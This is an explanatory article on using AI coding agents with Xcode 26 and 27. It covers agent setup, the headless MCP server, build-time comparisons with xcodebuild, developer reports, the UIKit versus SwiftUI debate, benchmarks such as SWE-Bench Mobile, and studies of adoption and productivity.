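
1. Open Xcode > Settings > Intelligence and click Add an Agent under Agents.
2. Enter a name, such as Devin.
3. Under Command, enter the program's full path, such as `/Users/ana/.local/bin/devin`.
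4. Under Arguments, enter `acp`.
5. Click Add, then select Devin in the coding assistant.

The full path matters because Xcode does not search the folders where the terminal looks for programs, and it does not expand `~` to the home folder. The command `which devin` prints the path.

An agent added this way gets Xcode's build and test tools automatically, as the built-in agents do, but it loses some of its own features. Developers cannot change Devin's model from Xcode's menu and must set it in the arguments instead, as in `acp --model opus`. Devin's slash commands (shortcuts that begin with `/`) do not appear in Xcode. According to Devin, some richer interactions are available only in the terminal. Developers who chose an outside agent for such features may be better off running it outside Xcode.

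Two programs can support the same protocol and still fail to work together. In *Xcode copilot agent*, developers tried to add GitHub Copilot to Xcode 26.6 and to a beta of Xcode 27. They entered the path and the recommended arguments, `--acp --stdio`, but got the error "JSON-RPC global stream failed", although the same version of Copilot worked in other editors. A reply said that tests had succeeded with Copilot 1.0.47, so trying that version is a reasonable first step. Sellers (2026) reported in *Apple has released a beta of Xcode 27.3, adding three new features* that the beta includes Copilot support in the coding assistant, so the problem should matter less in that version.

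### Running the tools without Xcode's window

With `mcp-server`, the background server from the fifth beta of Xcode 27, an outside agent keeps its tools after the developer quits Xcode. Developers call this headless mode. Three commands turn it on, open a project and show the result:

```
sudo xcrun mcp-server enable
xcrun mcp-server open ~/Developer/Larder/Larder.xcodeproj
xcrun mcp-server status
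```

Agents still connect through `mcpbridge` and need no new registration. skills.sh's *axiom-xcode-mcp* (2026) describes the bridge as the transport and `mcp-server` as the service. The agent and the project's folder each need approval.

Novichkov's test used a small reading list app. With Xcode closed, the agent could create the project, build it, draw previews and check the app in the simulator. Xcode's window appeared only once, during the export of Apple's skills. Novichkov chose a new, simple app for the demonstration, so the test shows that the agent and Xcode's tools work together, but not how well they work on a large project.

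The server is no longer limited to betas. The status command works in the finished Xcode 27.0, according to Glama, and van der Lee used the service in November with the release candidate of 27.2, on a project with about 200 targets. (A target is a part of a project that Xcode builds separately, such as an app, a widget or a library.)

Turning on a background server requires an administrator's password. According to skills.sh, this may not be possible on the shared machines used for continuous integration (CI), which build and test every change automatically. Companies that rent CI machines by the minute may therefore have to keep using command-line builds, even though a background server seems well suited to CI.

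### Comparing the bridge with command-line builds

Agents could build Apple apps long before mcpbridge existed. Xcode comes with `xcodebuild`, a command-line program that builds and tests a project without opening a window. Any agent that can run terminal commands can use it without an MCP connection, and it works well in scripts. Its log is long, so van der Lee had for some time used a script to shorten it before the agent received it.

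Apple's bridge is also somewhat faster. van der Lee (2026), in *Xcode MCP vs xcodebuild*, built the same large project both ways on an M3 Max, with the same version of Xcode and no language model involved. The order of the two methods alternated, and each build waited until the Mac was mostly idle. These are the median times in seconds:

| Type of build | `xcodebuild` | Xcode's MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
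| Everything, with nothing stored from earlier builds | 92.2 | 82.8 |
| Everything, with stored results | 51.6 | 42.2 |
| After a change inside one function | 33.4 | 24.6 |
| With a compile error | 31.6 | 21.6 |
| With no changes at all | 20.0 | 13.2 |

Both methods use the same compiler, and the faster one saves a few seconds whether the build is long or short. That is about 10% of the time for a complete build and about a third for a build with no changes.

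Agents mostly run short builds, one after another. When van der Lee repeated a build after small edits, as an agent would, it took 17.9 seconds through MCP and 27.8 seconds with `xcodebuild`. An agent that builds 40 times a day would save six to seven minutes with MCP. The tests come from one project on one Mac, and 20 of the 123 builds were excluded because another agent was using the machine. A small app would probably save less time, and the model's thinking time would be the same either way.

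Van der Lee found MCP faster for small test runs. Switching between the methods is slow, so it is best to have the agent use one for a whole task.

### XcodeBuildMCP

XcodeBuildMCP is an older, independent tool that serves the same purpose and is maintained by the company Sentry. It gives agents MCP tools that run `xcodebuild` and Apple's other command-line programs and return organized results instead of a raw log. Xcode does not have to be open.

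It was especially useful with Xcode 26.3, whose own tools could not control the simulator. Lemeden had been using workarounds for this and other gaps, and expected Xcode 27's tools to make many of them unnecessary.

The two can also work together. Glama's *Xcode IDE MCP Bridge (`xcrun mcpbridge`)* shows that the connection that XcodeBuildMCP's developers had planned now exists. The developer adds `xcode-ide` to the project's `.xcodebuildmcp/config.yaml`:

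```yaml
schemaVersion: 1
enabledWorkflows: ["simulator", "debugging", "xcode-ide"]
```

XcodeBuildMCP then starts Apple's bridge and exposes the bridge's tools under longer names, such as `xcode_tools_XcodeListWindows`. The agent can use the command line for builds and Xcode for previews and documentation. But it now has two ways to build the project, so it's a good idea to specify one in `AGENTS.md`.

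| | `xcodebuild` | XcodeBuildMCP | Xcode's MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with Xcode closed | Yes | Yes | From Xcode 27, after an administrator turns it on |
| Returns an organized list of errors | Not by default | Yes | Yes |
| Draws previews | No | Only through Apple's bridge | Yes |
| Controls the simulator | No, but related programs can start it | Yes | From Xcode 27 |
| Best use | CI and existing scripts | Xcode 26, or machines without administrator access | Daily work on a developer's own Mac |

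In June, two months before Apple's headless server, Vaughan advised using XcodeBuildMCP whenever Xcode cannot show a window. That advice still applies to Xcode 26 and to machines where nobody can enable the server. For someone with Xcode 27 on their own Mac, Apple's tools now do most of the same work without extra software.

Xcode's MCP tools don't include Instruments, Apple's program for measuring an app's speed, memory and energy use. The developer in *Feature Request* wanted an agent to profile an app, find what slows it down, fix the code and measure again. Someone replied that Xcode's tools can't control Instruments but that other people have written MCP servers for it. An Apple employee asked the developer to file a formal request.

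### The simulator in Claude Code's Mac app

On 21 July 2026, Anthropic added one of these abilities to its own software by releasing a simulator pane for the desktop version of Claude Code (Mendes, 2026, *Claude Code brings live iOS app testing into its Mac app*). Claude builds the app and opens it beside the conversation. It can then look at the screen, tap buttons and change the code until the feature works. The developer can watch or use the app at any time.

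The feature began as a public beta for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. It requires version 1.24012.0 or later of the Claude app on a Mac. The Mac must also have Xcode and its iOS platform installed, because the feature uses Apple's simulator.

The pane resembles what Apple announced for Device Hub in June, but it arrived while Xcode 27 was still in beta. It removes one of the main reasons for developers who already work in Claude's Mac app to switch to Xcode during a task, since they and an agent can both try the app they're building in the same place.

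## What developers built and what they reported

In the best-known project from the first weeks of Xcode 26.3, the developer Steve Troughton-Smith asked Codex to convert an old version of his game SameGame completely from Objective-C to modern Swift. He also gave it a file describing his coding style. According to his posts, quoted by Tsai, one request turned 5,400 lines of Objective-C into 2,900 lines of Swift. Codex also replaced outdated Apple functions, and he only had to update a few old project settings himself.

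Troughton-Smith wrote a longer account in March, High Caffeine Content's *A Month With OpenAI's Codex* (2026). He had Codex convert a ten-year-old version of his app from Objective-C to Swift, choosing that version because he had since rewritten the app in Swift himself and could compare the results. The converted app built and ran the first time, and its sound, gameplay and animated settings screen all worked. It also had fewer lines of code than the original, though Swift code is usually shorter than the equivalent Objective-C.

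Troughton-Smith did the conversion in OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac, not in Xcode. He had already switched to the app, where the agent could make more drastic changes to a project's folders, and he says he effectively never went back. SameGame is therefore good evidence of what Codex could do in February 2026, but weak evidence about Xcode's own integration.

Days earlier, after his half hour with Codex in Xcode, he had refused to let it loose on his existing apps. He mostly kept to that. None of the projects in his account has Codex editing the current code of one of his larger Apple apps:

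| Project | What Codex did | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline app | Built a new app in Xcode 26.3 | An hour or two | Working prototype for Mac and iPad |
| SameGame for Android | Ported the converted Swift version | Two sessions | Published on Google Play |
| Lights Off for Android | Ported the current iPhone app | An evening and a morning | Published on Google Play |
| Capture-the-flag game | Moved a 12-year-old Unity game to Apple's SpriteKit | One night of prompting | Playable, then shelved |
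| Pastel for Windows | Recreated parts of a 70,000-line iPhone app | Part of a month | Unfinished, and the test version does not save data |
| Coppice | Located bugs in a 72,000-line Mac app | Not given | He fixed the bugs by hand and released the app |

When the Android version of SameGame first ran, its buttons, menus and logic did not work. The developer had Codex go back to the iPhone code at each step until everything matched.

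All of this cost him $20, the price of a month of ChatGPT Plus. The timeline app used 7% of his limit, which OpenAI had temporarily doubled, so it would normally have used 14%. He says he would have hit the normal limit every week.

Troughton-Smith read some of Codex's code during the first days and found it much like his own. He soon stopped because he decided there was nothing to gain from reading it. He says he almost always had a handwritten app for Codex to copy, which served as a detailed specification. Someone building a new app has no such reference, so they may have less reason to trust code they haven't read.

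Developers can also check a conversion more strictly than he did. Willison (2026) quotes an account of moving part of the Ladybird browser from C++ to Rust with coding agents. The job took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. The new code had to give exactly the same output as the old, and a large test suite, more thorough than most iPhone apps have, confirmed that it did.

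### Other projects and some failures

Most other success stories from early 2026 involve small, new apps. On the day of the announcement, the blogger Matt Birchler made a very simple app with sound effects and haptics (vibrations that respond to touch). He wrote in Birchtree's *Xcode gets agentic coding* that the app took "no time", but he had yet to try more serious work and doubted that Xcode would catch up with Claude Code.

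*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, includes a larger set of 26 realistic apps built in SwiftUI with Claude Code. Human developers verified that the apps worked. This shows that developers and an agent can produce working SwiftUI apps together, but not that the agent can do it alone.

Large, old programs were harder. In the Hacker News thread about the release, one commenter described a 25-year-old computer-aided design program written in very unusual C++, with some files too long for GitHub Copilot to accept. Claude could search the text but could not use the IDE's knowledge of how the code fits together. The commenter called it "still useless" on that project, even with far more guidance than other people recommended. But they thought Apple was right to open Xcode's own capabilities to agents, since that addresses part of the problem.

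Models can also fail before they write any code. In *Best AI Coding Agent for iOS Development (2026)*, Andrews (2026) describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor's AI in December 2025 how an iPhone app could block other apps when a timer runs out. All three said Apple's Screen Time functions did not allow it. Four months later, Andrews had an app on the App Store that does this. The article promotes the app, so it is not neutral, but the app's existence contradicts the models' answer. A developer who gets a "no" from an agent should ask for the documentation behind it.

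Several people on Hacker News had trouble with the first release candidate within hours. One tried three kinds of model provider, and Xcode crashed so badly that it would no longer open. Claude put another developer's files in the wrong folder, though it worked fine afterwards. A third reported that the agent kept offering to run the app, then said it couldn't and got stuck trying to build it from the command line.

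The developers who wrote these accounts chose what to publish, and someone who gets a working game in one evening is more likely to post about it than someone who gives up after an hour. We can't calculate a success rate from these posts without knowing how many people tried. The posts also rarely include a comparison. When Troughton-Smith writes that he got weeks of code in an instant, he is estimating how long the work would have taken him.

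The amount of code doesn't help much either. One Hacker News commenter wrote about 31,000 lines in Xcode in under a month without any AI. Writing code is also only part of releasing an app. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's review among the remaining steps, which it says can be slow even when the code is simple.

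### Was the reception "overwhelmingly positive"?

When the final version came out, 9to5Mac's *Apple releases Xcode 26.3 with support for agentic coding* described the reception since the first release candidate as "overwhelmingly positive." As evidence, it cites Troughton-Smith's posts and several YouTube videos, two of which feature Apple employees (the head of the Xcode team and a product manager). It also cites the conversion of a whole app to Swift, which Troughton-Smith says he did outside Xcode.

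Many developers were pleased. Jordan Morgan, quoted by Tsai, called the release "a fantastic start for Xcode" and a wonderful place to begin for people who had not yet tried Claude Code or Codex. Morgan expected the agents to revive neglected side projects and wrote that there was "no going back" after learning to use them. Morgan also singled out a small improvement in Xcode, where developers can select a long request and delete it with ordinary Mac shortcuts, which is awkward in the terminal.

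Paul Haddad was more reluctant to praise the agents, writing that he hated to say it but they were "pretty good," at least on a test project. Besides the temptation to skim, described earlier, he was concerned about copyright, "which for some reason companies seem to ignore," but he didn't elaborate.

Copyright raises at least two problems here. A model trained on other people's code may reproduce some of it, and the developer would then be distributing that code without following its license. This risk is probably smaller for SameGame than for a new app, since Codex was translating Troughton-Smith's own code. The developer may also have a weak claim to own what the agent wrote, because copyright in the United States protects only what a human author contributes. That problem is harder to dismiss for anyone who, like Troughton-Smith, releases apps without writing any of the code.

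Rui Carmo found Apple's support for MCP "unusually open" and thought the company had carefully integrated the agent with the editor. But Carmo, writing before Apple added permissions, was uneasy about the lack of "the usual guardrails." Carmo was also disappointed by an apparent lack of skills, though 26.3 did support them.

The Hacker News discussion was far from overwhelmingly positive. One of its most discussed comments accused Apple of "building castles in the sky while the foundation is rotting away" and asked for a couple of years of nothing but bug fixes and faster performance. Dozens of replies listed older faults:

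- The debugger pauses for seconds at a time or fails to show the values of variables.
- Xcode freezes on large projects.
- Old simulators fill the disk.
- Updates make Xcode the default program for opening JSON files again.
- Project files cause conflicts when several people change them.

Others defended Xcode. One person who had used it for ten years said it had only improved, and another considered it among the most advanced IDEs. A commenter who disagreed with the critics' priorities wrote that a lack of AI would be "an existential risk" for Xcode. Someone replied that developers need Xcode to get their apps into the App Store, so it faces no such risk and Apple has little reason to improve it.

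Comments on the agents were more favorable than comments on Xcode. One developer called the release "huge news" and had envied web developers' tools. Another thought MCP mattered most because it lets developers use agents other than Claude and Codex. Some developers already did without most of Xcode. One hadn't opened it in months because Claude could build the app, start the simulator and take screenshots through XcodeBuildMCP.

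On MacRumors' forum, people argued mainly about AI-written code in general. One reader trusted it about as much as they trusted Siri to turn on the right light. A programmer with 20 years of experience replied that this was badly misinformed, and got so many downvotes that they added a remark about people "being left behind in the dust." People also disagreed about the term "vibe coding," which the programmer had used for their own work and several others understood to mean accepting whatever the model writes without reading it.

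Forums attract complaints, and most of these comments appeared within a day of the announcement, when few people could have used 26.3 for long, so they don't show that most developers disliked it. But 9to5Mac's description was too strong. It would be fairer to say that many developers who tried the agents were impressed, while many others were skeptical of AI or wanted Apple to fix Xcode first.

### First impressions of Xcode 27

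Apple has since addressed two of the complaints on Hacker News, about the assistant's place in the left sidebar and the old project file format. It did not say whether the complaints prompted the changes.

MacGeneration, a French site about Apple, tried the first beta of Xcode 27 in June. In *Prise en main de Xcode 27*, Furno (2026) writes that Apple has gone much further with AI than before, enough that people can create apps entirely from requests in ordinary language. Furno adds that vibe coding has brought many inexperienced newcomers to app development.

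The developers Tsai quoted the day after the announcement wrote more about other changes. Matt Gallagher pointed out that a new project now opens immediately in a temporary location and that developers can customize the toolbar. Troughton-Smith called the new minimum system versions "devastating" because many apps would have to drop older systems. Saagar Jha reported that the Swift compiler crashed on some tiny apps. Such crashes also matter for agents, which depend on the build to find their mistakes.

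A developer gave a more enthusiastic report in *Xcode 27 - you only need one window open*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. The developer uses Codex on an iPhone app and its server, both written in Swift, and claims to be "10x more productive," but disliked how much Codex did through the command line and wanted Xcode to give agents better access to files. Gui Rambo had made nearly the same complaint about 26.3. The tenfold figure is an impression, and the studies below show that developers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

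### Do agents write better UIKit than SwiftUI?

Apple has two main frameworks for building iPhone interfaces. With UIKit, the older one, the developer writes out each step of creating and changing the screen. With SwiftUI, the developer describes how the screen should look for the current data, and the framework works out the steps. To show a recipe's name in Larder, the code might look like this:

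```swift
// UIKit
let label = UILabel()
label.text = recipe.name
view.addSubview(label)

// SwiftUI
Text(recipe.name)
```

The UIKit version also needs code to position the label and update it if the name changes. Apple has promoted SwiftUI as the future for years, so some people were surprised when two prominent developers reported that agents did better with UIKit.

Troughton-Smith wrote in February that Codex in Xcode was "way better" at creating great apps with UIKit, or its Mac equivalent AppKit, than with SwiftUI. Rambo replied that every attempt to have a language model create a SwiftUI app had ended in frustration, but a couple of days with a UIKit app had produced very interesting results.

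Troughton-Smith suspected that models have seen much more UIKit code in training and that its more rigid structure helps them. Rambo blamed SwiftUI's syntax. Models lost track of opening and closing braces in complex screens and put too much of the app's logic into the screen's code, which Rambo had not seen with UIKit.

*Why Xcode's AI Writes Better SwiftUI* disagrees about the syntax and argues that SwiftUI is difficult for agents because it is "opinionated," meaning Apple expects developers to structure their code in particular ways. If so, Apple's guides inside Xcode should help, because they describe those expectations.

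The training explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Apple LLM Generating SwiftUI*, a post on Tsai's blog, covers Apple's research on training a model to write interface code. The researchers found that such code was extremely rare even in carefully chosen training data, in some cases under 1% of the examples. Because this figure covers interface code in general, it could explain why models struggled with interfaces, but not why they did better with one Apple framework than the other.

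Compiler errors may also contribute. A Hacker News commenter complained that a missing parenthesis in a SwiftUI screen can produce an error saying only that the code is too complex. That message gives an agent little help in finding the mistake, while many UIKit mistakes produce an error on the line that caused them. An agent in Xcode can at least render a SwiftUI preview and check the result. But another commenter, who had tried this with separate tools, said the models noticed when a button was missing, but not when the layout was wrong or something was too big.

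In a 2025 article on Jacob's Tech Tavern, published before Xcode 26.3, Jacob Bartlett asked whether developers should "start migrating back to UIKit." Bartlett argued that agents had removed UIKit's main disadvantages, which were that it took longer to write and needed more code. Bartlett also gave reasons unrelated to AI, finding SwiftUI weaker in interaction, responsiveness and animation, and noting that even something as basic as a camera preview still needs some UIKit.

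Even when an agent writes UIKit's extra code, the developer still has to read it, and the harness sends it to the model at each step. A reader of Tsai's blog similarly objected that having agents write a separate app for every platform saves typing but multiplies the code to review.

The comparison between UIKit and SwiftUI was not a fair test. Troughton-Smith's style file told Codex to use UIKit and avoid SwiftUI, and he gave it a project template he had refined for his own work. He also knows UIKit extremely well, so he could correct mistakes quickly. Rambo compared a recent UIKit project with all earlier attempts at SwiftUI, some of which may have used weaker models.

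Models have also changed a lot. In Cocoa with Love's *LLMs twelve months later*, Matt Gallagher recalls trying to build a 400-line SwiftUI app with Copilot when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Copilot could handle only about 100 lines at a time, and essentially every line needed rewriting. By 2026, *iOSWorld* had its 26 SwiftUI apps, and the developer who claimed a tenfold gain was using SwiftUI too. Apple also gave agents SwiftUI skills in Xcode 27. Agents therefore probably no longer fail with SwiftUI as they did in Rambo's early attempts, but UIKit may still be easier for them.

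To settle the question, a test would need a current agent to build the same screens in both frameworks from equally good instructions. Developers would then judge the results without knowing which model or prompt produced them. None of the benchmarks below does this, and until one does, the February reports are a weak reason to rewrite a working SwiftUI app. A developer starting a new app could have an agent build one difficult screen in each framework and compare the results.

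### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give agents a fixed set of tasks, so failures count as well as successes. The most relevant one for large iPhone apps is *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses 50 features that engineers had built for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app with about 500,000 lines of Swift and Objective-C. For each feature, agents got a written description, usually with a design, and had to write the code changes.

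The best combinations of agent and model completed six of the 50 tasks, or 12%. They did better when a task required changes to one or two files (18%) than when it required changes to seven or more (2%). The agent mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks in Cursor but only 2% in OpenCode.

Tian and colleagues attribute 54% of the failures to missing feature flags, switches that let a company turn a new feature on or off for some users. Whether a new feature needs a flag depends partly on local convention, so a line in the project's `AGENTS.md` requiring one for every new feature might prevent many of these failures.

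The tests are also seriously limited because they only check the text of the changes for signs of the right edits and never compile or run the app. An agent could pass with code that does not build, or fail with working code that takes an unexpected approach. The models date from early 2026 or before, so 12% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by 1 September Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the tasks in a well-known benchmark of Python repairs. But those tasks are mostly small fixes in a language that is common in training data, so an agent that does well on them could do much worse on a large Swift app.

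Google's benchmark for Android apps is a closer match in time and type of work, though not in platform. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code completed 40% of 30 long tasks, according to the 11 November results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). With so few tasks, the true rate could be between 24% and 56%. On average, the agent got about 81% of the way to a complete solution, so its failed attempts still included much of the work. The full set took about 71 hours and cost about $1,575, or around two and a half hours and $52 per task.

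*AppEval* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that installs and runs repaired apps on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS. Five agents fixed between 22% and 90.5% of the Android apps on the first attempt. Xie and colleagues warn against applying these figures to iOS until they have checked iOS results.

Swift has a smaller benchmark of its own, *SwiftEval*. Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025) wrote its 28 problems by hand because existing Swift tests were mostly automatic translations from Python. They tested 44 models and found that scores dropped on problems requiring features specific to Swift, especially for small models. The problems test short pieces of code, not whole apps. MacPaw, the Ukrainian software company behind the benchmark, has also added a SwiftUI category, but it contains no problems yet.

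### How many developers use agents

JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The survey covers all kinds of software, and JetBrains sells tools to developers, but the large sample includes people who would not blog about their experience.

Amplifying's *Swift Coding Agents* measures Apple developers' work more directly by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. In October 2026, 42.6% of the pull requests in public Swift projects on GitHub (168,000 of 395,000) carried a sign that an agent had been involved. Claude Code accounted for 79% of those with a sign, but this somewhat overstates its lead because some agents leave no public sign, and Amplifying can't detect Gemini's terminal agent at all. The count also excludes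 private projects, where companies develop most commercial apps.

Developers' use of coding agents does not show that the agents' work is good. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) looked at which pull requests from agents maintainers accepted. In Android projects, they accepted all translation changes and 88% of interface changes, but a smaller share of changes to a project's structure. In iOS projects, the differences in acceptance rates between types of task were small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that maintainers of iOS apps should reserve agents for particular kinds of work.

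### Whether agents save time

Susan Prescott, Apple's head of developer relations, said in the announcement that agentic coding "supercharges productivity." Neither Apple's claim nor the enthusiastic posts included measurements. Studies that measure speed mostly cover other languages and older tools, and their results conflict.

The best-known experiment is by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Randomizing matters because developers who choose for themselves may save AI for the easier tasks.

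Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes when they had needed 119. Anyone who reports being twice or ten times as fast could be making the same kind of mistake.

The 19% figure is out of date as a description of current agents. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which left less for AI to contribute. METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, METR called part of the new results "very weak evidence" because of selection effects. Such effects are hard to avoid now because developers who rely on agents may refuse to take part in an experiment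 that makes them work without one.

Other trials found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an AI assistant were 26% more productive on average, but most of the gain was among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In an earlier experiment, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster. Experience may explain part of the difference from METR's results, since a newcomer has more to learn from an assistant than someone who has maintained the same project for five years.

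Faster coding may also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams' work. In May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing pull requests, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data can't prove that AI caused these increases. To find out whether an agent saves time, a developer would need to time the whole job, including reviews and repairs.
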